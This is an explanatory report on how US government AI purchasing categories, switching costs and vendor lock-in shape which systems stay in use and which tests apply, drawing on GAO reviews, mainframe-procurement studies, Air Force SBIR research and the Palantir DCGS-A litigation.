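# How government purchasing categories decide which AI systems stay in use and which safety tests apply

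## Purchasing categories, lock-in and assurance

Governments obtain most of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, and they can legally buy it in several ways. An agency can run a small trial, pay a firm to build a prototype, place an order on a contract that another office signed years earlier, or agree prices for a whole department at once. These purchasing categories differ in who may compete, how long the money lasts, who signs, and which tests the system must pass. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases. They found agencies trying a wide range of approaches and judged it too soon to tell which work best.

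An agency's choice of purchasing category has lasting effects on assurance and on how hard it is to leave the vendor. Economists call an agency locked in when switching to a better rival would cost more than the agency would gain. Assurance is the evidence from tests, reviews and monitoring that a system does what the agency requires without unacceptable harm.

### Instrument, pathway and budget status

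In the US Department of Defense (DOD), the terms "prototype", "rapid program" and "program of record" belong to three separate systems. The first governs the deal with the vendor, the second governs the reviews and tests, and the third governs the budget. People often use the terms as if they were stages of a single process.

The contracting instrument is the legal form of the deal. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary contracts. DOD may also sign an other transaction agreement (OTA), which is not subject to the FAR. Officials and the company then negotiate terms from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first granted this authority in 1989, for research, and later extended it to prototypes and production. One purpose is to attract firms that dislike the government's accounting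 rules and intellectual property terms. DOD committed $1.8 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. An OTA has no standard test requirement or data licence, so officials have to think of these terms and negotiate them.

An acquisition pathway is the set of reviews, documents and tests required of a defense program. DOD has offered six pathways since January 2020 under its Adaptive Acquisition Framework, and GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) describes the four that apply to weapon systems. The urgent pathway should deliver in under two years. The middle tier allows five years to field either a working prototype or proven technology in quantity. The major capability pathway takes complex systems through formal decisions called milestones, and the software pathway delivers code in short, repeated releases. An official called the decision authority approves the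 program's plan and may streamline its reviews and test requirements.

Statute limits that freedom. *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways*, from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, explains that officials can waive a statutory requirement only if a statute permits it. A program also cannot avoid the legal size thresholds by splitting itself across several pathways. DOD amended the framework as recently as April 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, and is rebuilding much of the system around it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* describes an overhaul that extends from requirements to testing.

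A program's budget status depends on whether it appears in the department's plans for future funding. The main plan is the Future Years Defense Program, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as a five-year projection of funding and staff. The fiscal 2026 edition runs to 2030. The DAU glossary (2021) defines a program of record as one that appears in this plan, but it also gives a looser definition, a program that has passed formal initiation, "normally Milestone B". The looser definition ties a budget term to an event on a pathway, which may explain some of the confusion. A line in the plan is only a forecast, because Congress still has to approve the money. But an office with such a line starts each budget round from an existing figure, while an office that paid for a trial out of spare funds has to find the money again.

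GAO states that pathways are separate from the contracting approach, and offices in its sample of 18 weapon programs mix the two freely. The Army began a ground-based air defense system in 2018 on the urgent pathway and paid for prototypes through OTAs. It fielded its first vehicles in 2021, then used a FAR contract to buy the rest. The Space Force is prototyping a command-and-control system for missile-warning satellites on the middle tier, with four teams under OTAs. It plans to move to the software pathway in 2028 and may use either OTAs or FAR contracts after that. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense narrowed the choice for software by telling DOD's components to use OTAs by default on the software pathway, which suits many AI tools.

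People may already depend on a system labeled a "prototype". The Space Development Agency, for example, planned to field more than 100 satellites by 2026 entirely through prototype OTAs, with no production award.

### One tool, from trial to department-wide use

An Army depot might spend six months trying a small company's software on twenty helicopters. The software reads maintenance logs and predicts which parts will fail. This is a pilot, a trial purchase limited in scale or time, often with lighter rules. A pilot has no legal form of its own, so the depot might use a small FAR contract, an OTA or an order on somebody else's contract. A pilot keeps risk small only if someone decides at the end whether to stop. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) stopped one in January 2023, retiring software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials told GAO that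 the software improved too little on existing tools to justify the extra cost.

The tool needs an authorization to operate before the depot connects it to live records. This is a responsible official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system on government networks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 to obtain one before deploying purchased AI. The official assesses a particular configuration of software, hosting and connections. The authorization is mainly a judgement about security, so a tool can have one even if its predictions are poor.

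The depot likes the results, and the Army now wants a version that covers every helicopter type. It invites proposals, picks two companies and signs a prototype OTA with each. Statute sets conditions for such agreements, and most meet them by including a "nontraditional" defense contractor.

If one of the prototypes succeeds, the Army can buy the tool in quantity from that company without a new competition, provided it awarded the original agreement competitively and included this option in it. This follow-on production award can be another OTA or a FAR contract. When the Army uses this option, the only competition takes place while the product is unfinished, and a rival whose product matures a year later cannot compete for the production award.

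The follow-on authority appeals to program offices because it is faster. In GAO's sample, officials of the two programs that planned to use it cared more about skipping the competition than about which type of agreement they signed. Ten of the 18 offices moved, or planned to move, from prototype OTAs to FAR contracts without using the authority. Officials said FAR contracts gave them a better view of contractors' costs and less risk of overpaying. Nobody knows how typical this is, because GAO drew the sample from three weapon portfolios and DOD's records are poor. GAO identified 48 awards that DOD had reported as FAR production contracts following from prototypes, but DOD had reported only seven of them correctly.

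Mechanics across the Army now rely on the tool, and its managers want steady funding. When they secure a line in the five-year plan and an office to run it, the tool becomes a program of record. The vendor, software and contract can all stay the same, but the managers can now expect continued funding. The scrutiny often changes too, because a formal program follows an acquisition pathway. For larger programs, that pathway includes operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions.

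Other commands ask for the software. The department negotiates an enterprise agreement to avoid writing a new contract each time. This single contract lets the whole organisation order the vendor's products at agreed prices. The price list may well include products that no depot ever tried.

Last, a civilian agency with its own helicopters finds the tool on an existing contract run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, and places an order under it. This is much faster than awarding a new FAR contract, which VA leaders told GAO can take two years. But the order is bound by the existing contract's terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool that helps communities write disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. Under the existing terms, FEMA could not require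 the vendor to test the tool after award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

In practice, agencies skip steps or take them in another order, and sometimes they never mention AI. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not listed as a requirement.

Usual practice, from which individual agreements can depart, looks like this:

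| Category | Who may compete | How long the money lasts | Who approves | Tests that normally attach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Depends on the instrument; sometimes one vendor only | To the end of the trial | The office running the trial and its contracting officer | The trial itself; authorization to operate if the tool touches live systems |
| Prototype OTA | Firms or consortium members that answer the agency's call, within statutory conditions | To the end of the prototype project | An agreements officer; a senior procurement executive in exceptional cases | Whatever the agreement and the pathway require |
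| Follow-on production award | Only participants in the successful prototype | The negotiated term; ten years in one Army case | An agreements or contracting officer | Successful completion of the prototype, then the pathway's tests |
| Program of record | Not a purchase; each contract under it has its own competition | A five-year plan, with money voted by Congress | The decision authority, budget officials and Congress | The pathway's tests, with operational testing for larger programs |
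| Enterprise agreement | Rivals at signing, if the agency holds a competition; afterwards only the vendor | The agreement's term, with separate funds for each order | A contracting officer for the agreement and for each order | Authorization to operate; others only if the agreement includes them |
| Order on an existing contract | Only firms already on that contract | To the end of the order | The ordering agency's contracting officer | Authorization to operate; others only if the existing terms allow them |

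### What leaving costs

A switching cost arises, in the definition of Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it must duplicate for any new one. Let *G* be the rival's advantage, in quality and price together, over the years the buyer expects to use the product. Let *S* be the switching cost. The buyer does better by moving only if *G* is larger than *S*, and it is locked in when

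0 < *G* < *S*.

Keeping an existing AI system can be cheaper even when a rival is better. If a rival would save the Army $2 million a year but switching would cost $7 million, the Army would lose $1 million over three years and gain $3 million over five. An office that can count on only one year of funding therefore has reason to keep its current system, even if switching would save money over a longer period.

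The inequality also means that the incumbent can charge up to *S* more than an equally good rival before the buyer gains by switching. Vendors know this, so they compete for the first sale with low introductory prices. Klemperer explains that in the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later high price. In most fuller models, profits are higher and society loses overall, though Klemperer concedes that convincing empirical evidence is scarce. Economists have measured an incumbent's advantage in federal purchases of mainframe computers. The low-then-high pattern is clearest where buyer and seller negotiate prices individually, as they do in most large government deals. The office that gets the low introductory price may not be the one that pays the higher price later.

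For an AI tool, *S* has several parts. The first, for the helicopter software, is the data format, because years of cleaned and labelled logs may be stored in a structure that only the vendor's product can read. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists such structures, proprietary interfaces and acquired skills as sources of dependence.

Data rights are a separate matter, since an agency can have a readable file but lack permission to share it. FEMA staff could not share an AI model's assessments of disaster damage with state and federal partners because the agency had not secured certain rights when it awarded the contract. If the Army lacked rights to its mechanics' corrections, a new vendor would have to start from raw logs.

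Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists what users of language models build up around one provider: conversation history, configured tools, credentials and access policies, links to other applications, and libraries of prompts. Switching also involves training staff and rebuilding work routines. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) counts rebuilding routines among the burdens that deter even well-resourced organisations from switching.

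Security approval and repeated testing are a greater burden for a government than for most firms. The rival's product needs its own authorization to operate, and the agency must run its evaluations again. Both steps exist to protect people, but a rule that demands thorough tests of every new system and leaves the installed one alone raises *S*. It therefore protects the position of an incumbent that may never have passed the same tests. Periodic retesting of the incumbent would reduce that advantage. If an agency uses a model through the vendor's cloud, the version may have changed since the last evaluation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) points out that a dedicated copy does not change unexpectedly.

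Whether these costs are large for language models is disputed. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that dependence on a model provider locks buyers in less than dependence on a finished application, because several providers offer comparable models and the buyer's own code stays portable. Usage data give this view some support. Taboga reports that closed models, whose owners do not release them for others to run, handled about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments by which vendors meter use), against $0.23 for open models that reached some 90% of their performance. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US companies had 23% of the traffic. The two shares are not directly comparable, but customers plainly do switch when the price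 gap is wide.

OpenRouter's customers, however, are a poor guide to how a defense department would behave. They chose a service built to make switching easy, and they don't need an official's approval to switch. For government, it seems more useful to ask which layer of the system an agency is locked into. A platform that holds an agency's data and permissions, and that thousands of people are used to working in, can stay in place while the model beneath it changes. The agency then depends on the platform's owner as much as before.

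### How lock-in can weaken assurance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) connects switching costs to safety through a mathematical model with a vendor and a buyer. The vendor first decides how much auditing to permit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer accepts any product that meets a fixed procurement floor, such as a set of required documents, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The vendor faces penalties only where evidence of harm exists. Monitoring benefits the buyer only through recourse, the share of its losses that it can recover with evidence, and the model divides that share by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. A buyer that cannot credibly threaten to leave recovers less, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces fewer penalties and spends less on prevention. It permits exactly as much auditing as the floor requires.

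In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With *s* at 9 and no independent audits, the vendor does enough to lower it to 0.37. Cutting *s* to 1 lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero. These values are illustrative, and most of the model's parameters are set to 1.

The model assumes that monitoring is useful only for recourse, which is questionable. An agency stuck with a system might watch it more closely, since it has to live with the failures and can sometimes correct them. This objection applies less to the finding on audit rights, because an auditor with independent access does not rely on the buyer's power to leave, and Burnat and Davidson show that sufficiently strong rights work at any level of lock-in. But somebody has to secure those rights, and an agency that orders on an existing contract may be unable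 to add them.

### When a standard locks in

Tests and clauses, like vendors, can become entrenched. A locked-in standard is a test, clause or approval that someone wrote for one purchase and that later buyers adopt as the norm. At the depot, engineers in the first pilot scored the software by the share of past part failures it would have caught. The prototype agreement copied that measure, as did the production award, and the civilian agency accepted it because it was already there. No one asked how many sound parts mechanics would remove because of false alarms.

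Klemperer describes a similar effect, called "excess early power", in markets for products. When buyers choose one after another and gain by matching each other, the preferences of early buyers count for more than those of later ones. This can happen even when changing later is not unreasonably hard. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though some economists dispute that it is inferior. Applying the idea to contract terms is an analogy, but matching has benefits there too. A contracting officer saves weeks by reusing a clause that lawyers have already cleared, and a vendor would rather meet one set of terms than twenty.

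The federal AI purchases that GAO reviewed show how early contract terms and tests could spread to later purchases. GSA reused terms from earlier AI purchases when it built USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots. Officials at the agencies in the review said they wanted vetted clauses to copy, and OMB has told agencies to share such language through a repository that GSA develops. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Agencies will therefore have few alternatives to an early test that looks usable. Reused language can also become outdated. Officials working on a VA tool for benefits claims found the department's standard security clauses insufficient and had to work on new ones.

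Agencies share their experience of AI purchases less readily than they share text. None of the four agencies whose policies GAO checked required staff to record lessons from these purchases. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another twelve months, and colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract had no record of the problem.

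A locked-in standard can outlast the company it was written for. If the Army replaces the helicopter software, the replacement must still score well on the depot's old measure. If that measure favours the way the incumbent's software works, it also becomes a switching cost. Taboga lists evaluation suites tuned to one model's behaviour among the causes of lock-in. Copying a good test is still worthwhile, because it spares later buyers the work of devising one and gives vendors a predictable target. But much of the first drafting happens in pilots, which often run under the lightest rules.

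## Federal mainframes and Air Force research contracts: what has been measured

Economists have measured in two settings how strongly one government purchase affects the next. One is the market for mainframes, the large central computers that federal agencies bought in the 1970s. The other is a program of small research awards that the US Air Force reformed in 2018. Neither involves today's AI services, which agencies rent and vendors may update every month, but both offer hundreds of comparable decisions, whereas the evidence on AI consists mostly of single cases.

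### How often agencies stayed with their mainframe vendor

An agency may buy from the same vendor again because it is locked in or simply because it likes the product. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, tried to separate these explanations. Greenstein compared the government's computer inventories across years to work out what each agency office bought between 1972 and 1983. The study covers standard commercial machines and excludes offices that already used several vendors. Its main sample has 559 to 613 purchases from the five largest vendors, depending on how Greenstein treated machines designed by two companies that had left the industry. Some buyers had no previous mainframe and therefore no incumbent vendor.

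Most offices with one vendor's machines bought from that vendor again (84% for Honeywell, 73% for Univac and 56% for IBM). IBM's figure is surprisingly low, since industry surveys of the period found that about 90% of its private customers stayed. A common explanation in federal computing was that Congressman Jack Brooks, whose Brooks Act of 1965 gave GSA authority over large computer purchases, favoured IBM's rivals.

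Greenstein used a multinomial logit to separate the effect of incumbency from that of buyers' preferences. This statistical model estimates how each fact about a buyer changes the odds that it picks one vendor over another. The model includes the office's agency, the size of system it wanted, the number of processors on site, and whether the system had a single dedicated job, as stand-ins for the office's preferences. For instance, offices that wanted large systems were more likely to choose Control Data, whichever vendor they had used before.

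Incumbency remained a strong predictor after these adjustments. For vendors other than IBM, Greenstein's estimates imply that having a system on site multiplied the odds of beating any given rival by about 17, before allowing for the age and size of the installed machines, though the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 50. The amount of equipment an office owned made little difference. This would fit switching costs that are mostly one-time work, such as setting up an operating system and training staff.

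The best clue to the cause of the incumbent's advantage comes from IBM's own product lines. Agencies had bought many of its 1400-series machines in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s its main products were the 360 and 370 families. A 360 could run the older programs only through emulation, in which the new computer imitates the old one, and government auditors considered this a poor long-term solution. An office with a 1400 therefore faced converting its programs even if it stayed with IBM. Greenstein found that IBM had no incumbent's advantage at offices without a 360 or 370, but at offices with one it did almost as well as other incumbents did with their own customers.

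If offices had stayed with IBM because they were generally satisfied with it, both groups should have favoured it. The gap between them suggests that compatibility mattered more, although offices that never moved to the 360 may have liked IBM less to begin with. Greenstein concedes that the data cannot fully separate switching costs from unmeasured satisfaction or from the effects of GSA's oversight. The published article, Greenstein (1993), also reports that agencies tended to buy from incumbents and that compatibility with their existing machines influenced the choice.

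These estimates describe who won, but incumbency can also affect whether rivals get to bid. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that an agency's long experience with a vendor influenced whether it held a competition. Even open competitions could have restrictive requirements. GAO's *Mainframe Procurements* (1990) reports that agencies committed $1.9 billion to mainframes and related equipment in the three and a half years to March 1989, and that 82% of the purchases by value required compatibility with existing systems. More than one vendor could sometimes meet that requirement, because several manufacturers made computers that could run IBM software.

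### What it cost to leave

GAO (1980) examined six computer replacements in which an agency held a competition and changed manufacturers. When comparing bids, the agencies allowed about $6 million in total for conversion costs, but GAO put the actual costs at more than $56 million. Converting software accounted for 43% of that sum, and running the old and new computers side by side accounted for another 36%. In five of the six purchases, the agency had allowed nothing for this overlap.

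The contractor at a Department of Energy computer center in Richland, Washington, expected to spend $366,424 on converting programs, based on a sample of 18 out of about 1,000. Two years later the estimate was $3.4 million. The 18 were benchmark programs, which the center used to test the bidders' machines. Such programs tend to be simple and well documented, and GAO judged that they did not represent the rest. In a separate case, VA spent nearly $8.5 million on converting its benefits software as a stopgap, although keeping the old computer until a redesigned system was ready would have cost $5.9 million.

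High conversion costs did not always make switching vendors a bad decision. GAO recalculated the competitions with fuller costs and found that the incumbent would have won two. In a third, the challenger was still cheaper. In the other three, the incumbent had declined to bid, stopped making computers or been disqualified. Six cases are too few to establish what was typical, and because the agency switched in all of them, they provide no evidence about agencies that stayed because they feared the cost.

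Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, identifies operating systems and application software as the main sources of switching costs, and argues that buyers partly choose their dependence on a vendor. An office that wrote its programs in a standard language could move them more easily than one that relied on features specific to its machine. In 1977, GAO estimated that the government spent about $450 million a year converting programs to run on different computers and could have avoided about 24% of that spending.

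Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) later studied organisations that were moving from mainframes to client/server systems, in which networked smaller computers share the work. Their data covered more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. They rejected vendor lock-in as an explanation of how users made the move, and looked instead to "co-invention", the work that users must do themselves to make a new technology useful. An organisation has to do much of that work whichever vendor it chooses, so a slow move to a new technology is weak evidence that the old vendor has locked in its customer.

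### When a buyer should ignore the switching cost

In the late 1970s, many agencies complained that GSA forced them to switch computer systems needlessly because it ignored conversion costs when comparing bids. GAO agreed with them. In *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, Cabral and Greenstein (1990) showed that ignoring conversion costs can still save the government money, because vendors bid differently when they expect those costs to be ignored.

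Suppose the incumbent can supply a computer for $8 million, a challenger can supply an equally good one for $9 million, and switching would cost the buyer $3 million. Everyone knows all three figures. If the buyer counts the switching cost, the challenger's offer totals at least $12 million, so the incumbent can win with a bid of up to $12 million. If the buyer commits to ignoring the switching cost, the incumbent must bid below $9 million. The buyer keeps the same vendor under either rule but pays about $3 million less under the second.

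If the two vendors' costs are reversed, the incumbent needs 9 and the challenger 8. When the buyer counts the switching cost, the challenger's lowest total is 11, and the incumbent wins at that price. When the buyer ignores it, the challenger wins with a bid just under 9. The buyer then spends 3 on switching, for a total of 12, so ignoring the switching cost now leaves the buyer worse off by 1.

The better rule for the whole government depends on the share of offices, *m*, that are tied to the costlier vendor. If GSA counts switching costs, the tied offices pay 11 and the others pay 12, for an average of 12 − *m*. If GSA ignores switching costs, the tied offices pay 12 and the others pay 9, for an average of 9 + 3*m*. The two averages are equal when *m* is three quarters. Below that share, ignoring switching costs is cheaper overall, even though some offices switch vendors when it looks wasteful.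 Cabral and Greenstein point out that nobody in the policy debate had discussed whether the main incumbents were the cheaper suppliers.

A buyer can also count only part of the switching cost, which keeps some pressure on the incumbent and still prevents the most expensive moves. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's simulations, the two vendors' costs are 1 and 1.1, half of the offices are tied to each vendor, and switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The government does best when it counts 21.5% of the switching cost. By their formula, an office then costs the government about 1.21 on average, compared with 1.35 if it ignores switching costs and 1.55 if it counts them in full.

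The policy of leaving conversion costs out of bid comparisons works only if vendors believe it. Once bids are in, an office that would have to pay for its own conversion wants to count that cost, and an incumbent that expects this will bid high. GSA could commit credibly because it chose the winner but did not have to go through the conversion itself. This also explains the complaints, since some offices bore costs that saved money elsewhere. After the debate, GSA began adding estimated conversion costs to the bids of incompatible vendors.

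Cabral and Greenstein's model has important gaps because it treats the machines as equally good and considers only one purchase. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that vendors can compete even more fiercely than usual for customers who will later be locked in. A vendor that expects to lose its advantage at renewal has less reason to discount the first sale, so part of the saving could disappear. No one has measured how much lower incumbents bid under GSA's earlier practice. GAO's savings estimate is also weak, because it assumed that bids would have been the same under either rule.

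### What carries over from mainframes to rented AI

The finding about IBM's product lines seems to apply best to language models. If a vendor retires a model and the replacement behaves differently, an agency must redo some of its prompts, tests and software connections even if it stays with that vendor, much as the owner of an IBM 1400 had to convert its programs. Moving to a rival then adds the least cost. An agency that wants real competition could therefore time its contracts to end when the vendor plans a major change. Small monthly updates are less useful for this, because each one disrupts little of what the agency has built.

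The size of the advantage measured for mainframes is a poor guide to its size for AI. GAO noted that a site might convert only once in eight years, and that staff who had learned from one conversion might be gone by the next. An agency that rents AI can gain experience faster and try two services in parallel without paying for a second machine room. But it could easily repeat Richland's error by testing a rival model on a few tidy tasks and badly underestimating the work needed for the rest. The Pentagon's replacement of one language model with others in 2026 offers more direct evidence on switching costs.

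Cabral and Greenstein's argument for ignoring switching costs is harder to apply when vendors' relative costs change quickly. If purchasers ignore switching costs, every office ends up with the cheapest vendor. If a rival then becomes cheaper, every office is tied to the costlier vendor, *m* is 1, and counting the switching cost would have been the better rule for the next purchase. A commitment to ignore switching costs is also hard to enforce, because an agency that orders AI on an existing contract usually makes its own choice and no outside body holds it to the commitment.

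An agency that switches systems must pay for new security approvals and evaluations, even if it left their cost out of the bid comparison. If it has set no money aside for them, it may be tempted to shorten the tests.

### Open and narrow topics at the Air Force

How a government words a request may also affect which firms it keeps buying from. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, through which federal agencies pay small firms for applied research. The Air Force had traditionally asked for very specific things, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In May 2018 it added open topics, which let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. A first-phase open award was worth about $50,000 for three months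 of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a conventional topic.

Policymakers worried that the old approach brought in few new firms and that some recipients, known as "SBIR mills", won repeated awards without selling much to the military or anyone else. Most SBIR technologies can reach military use only through a later contract from outside the program.

Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a cutoff, because better firms are more likely to win and a simple comparison of winners and losers would mislead. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available money determined where the award line fell. Firms just above and just below that line had nearly the same score, so chance largely decided which ones won. The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never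 won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them to January 2023.

The method would fail if evaluators could push favoured firms over the line. Howell and colleagues found no unusual cluster of firms just above it. The evaluators also scored separately and often disagreed, which would have made it hard for any one of them to manipulate the result.

The estimated effects of winning an award, in percentage points, were as follows:

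| Later outcome | Open topic | Conventional topic |
|---|---|---|
| A DOD contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | −8.6, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 | Negative, weakly significant |
| A highly original patent | +7 | No effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary of the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, gives the same main effects in rounded form. The margin of error around the contract figure is wide, but the difference between open and conventional awards persisted across many alternative calculations. The result for repeat awards is less certain. In the main sample, winning a conventional award raised the chance of further SBIR awards by roughly three times the average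 rate, but the estimate is only weakly significant. Data from 2003 to 2016, before open topics existed, also show an increase, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

Firms that applied to open topics were more often based near San Francisco, Boston or New York than firms that applied to conventional ones, and more of them already had venture capital. To find out whether this explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic before they applied to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for firm size, age and technology. The wording of the request therefore seems to matter for military contracts, while the effect on investors may depend more on who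 applies.

Howell and colleagues measured how narrow each conventional topic was by the spread of proposals within it. Winning under a broader topic led to more patents than winning under a narrow one, but made no significant difference to repeat awards. This weakens the case that narrow wording itself causes firms to keep returning. Something else about the conventional program might do so, such as firms having a reputation with its officials or employing staff who specialise in writing proposals.

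Howell and colleagues call these repeat awards "lock-in", but the word means something different here than it does for mainframes. The data don't show that the Air Force would have had to pay to choose another firm. The study measures how winning once helps a firm win again, but not what a better rival would have had to overcome.

Open topics could even produce the stronger kind of incumbent. The weapons company Anduril won its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Howell and colleagues did not study whether DOD could easily replace such a firm. They also did not measure the quality of what it sold, because they count any later contract with the firm as technology adoption, even if the contract covers a different product.

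Some of these findings should apply to AI. Open awards raised the chance of a later military contract by an estimated 16.4 percentage points among firms outside aerospace and defense, compared with 9.4 points across all proposals. Many AI tools come from firms of this kind, which build for private customers first. But the firms in the main sample had about 20 employees on average, and Howell and colleagues think that a small award helps partly because it shows investors that a very large customer is interested. A company that already sells a language model to millions of people does not need a $50,000 award for that purpose. The study also counts a separate contract after the research ends as success, which has no clear equivalent when an agency rents a finished service from the first day.

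In 2022, Congress required every part of DOD with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year, modeled on the Air Force's version. Open topics make it harder to plan tests for AI, because officials cannot write a detailed test for a product that nobody has proposed yet. A first-phase open award ends with a written report on whether the idea is feasible, so any requirement to test the working system would have to come from a later award or contract.

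## The Army's intelligence system and the Palantir enterprise agreement

In the 2010s, a US Army program office favoured its existing approach long before any company could bid. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) was the Army's main system for processing and sharing intelligence and weather data. Palantir, whose software combines records from many databases, wanted to supply the core of the next version. The Army asked for custom development instead, and in 2016 Palantir won a court order requiring the Army to reconsider. Palantir is now the incumbent, with an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion.

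### How the Army ruled out a finished product

DCGS-A grew out of the fighting in Kuwait and Iraq in the early 1990s, which persuaded DOD to connect its services' intelligence systems. According to the trial judge in the later dispute, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. USA* (Horn, 2016), the Army's part came to combine commercial, government-written and open-source software. Units used it worldwide, and because it was a program of record, its managers could expect money for a successor.

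By 2014 the technology was nearly obsolete, and the Army began planning a second version, Increment 2. It wanted to reuse units' existing hardware, and it considered a high percentage of the new functions already developed. The new version also had to work with other military command systems. These were sensible engineering aims, but they encouraged the Army to keep building on the old program.

The Army's own studies favoured buying more of the system ready-made. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, recommended in July 2014 that the Army buy a commercial cloud service and a commercial data platform, then add its specialised applications. A year later, Army analysts compared commercial software, government-owned software and a mixture of the two. They rated the mixture best and expected it to need only minor development. That same month, however, the Army concluded in a market research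 report that Increment 2 "cannot be procured as a commercial product". The report listed three functions as commercially unavailable but gave no supporting analysis.

The Army's questions to companies also favored developers over companies with finished products. In its first request for information, in August 2014, the Army asked about their experience managing similar software projects. Palantir replied that the Army could buy the core functions and integrate the rest. Army staff judged Palantir capable of supplying the data management upgrade and part of two other functions. But in its market research report, the Army dismissed Palantir's answers because the company had given no examples of experience relevant to developing Increment 2.

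In October 2015, the Army's senior procurement official approved using a single contractor for the whole job, reasoning that opening each order to competition would "interrupt development, ultimately increase price, and cause schedule slippages". The Army then sought a company to design, build and integrate the system over six years, beginning with an order that would reimburse the contractor's costs.

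Palantir already had military users by then. It told the Army that it ran 25 deployments at major Marine Corps commands, with more than 15,000 accounts at peak. DOD personnel had also made three formal requests for its platform. This was good evidence that people wanted the software, but it did not measure how accurately they worked with it.

### The commercial-products preference in court

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". A product can qualify if it is of a type that private customers use and the vendor has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. Minor changes for government use do not disqualify it.

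Agencies must research the market before they write new specifications, invite bids above a set value or place large orders on existing contracts. They must then use the research to determine whether a commercial product

- meets their requirements,
- could meet them after modification, or
- could meet them if the agency changed the requirements to a reasonable extent.

The third test matters most for a program like DCGS-A, because an office can otherwise exclude every finished product by adding one unusual requirement.

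Congress also hoped to save on testing, and a Senate report on the bill lists less "expensive product testing" among the benefits of buying proven products. The reasoning is that other customers have already exposed many of the faults. It is weaker if soldiers use a product differently from private customers or if the vendor keeps changing it. A preference for commercial products can therefore reduce how much new test evidence a buyer expects, as well as open the market to new vendors.

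GAO, which hears complaints about federal contract competitions, denied Palantir's protest in May 2016. Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on June 30. The next day, the government issued a written determination that Increment 2 was not a commercial item. In November, Horn ruled that the Army had failed to make the required determination before it asked for bids. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the law.

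The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the order in September 2018, in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*. The judges wrote that the Army had repeated notice that commercial products might meet its needs but excluded them with almost no explanation. They found evidence that Palantir's software might provide each of the three functions the Army had called unavailable.

Neither court ordered the Army to buy from Palantir, and the Federal Circuit accepted that agencies need not document their determination if the record lets a court follow their reasoning. Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling would change. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018) called it potentially one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents, while Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, asked whether it was "Much Ado About Nothing". An agency that gives a reasoned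 comparison can probably still choose custom development.

The lawsuit made the Army consider commercial software, and in 2019 the Army chose Palantir through a competition. The work could be worth more than $800 million over ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley's data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

Later orders attracted less competition. In June 2025 the Army ordered $14.9 million of Palantir licences under a successor contract for the same intelligence program. The contract database HigherGov lists the order as "full and open" competition, with one bid received.

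Palantir still uses the commercial-products law against agencies that prefer custom work. In May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency for refusing to consider a commercial product for its data analysis system. But the law helps a commercial rival trying to replace Palantir much less, because an agency that keeps an installed commercial product already satisfies the law's preference for commercial products.

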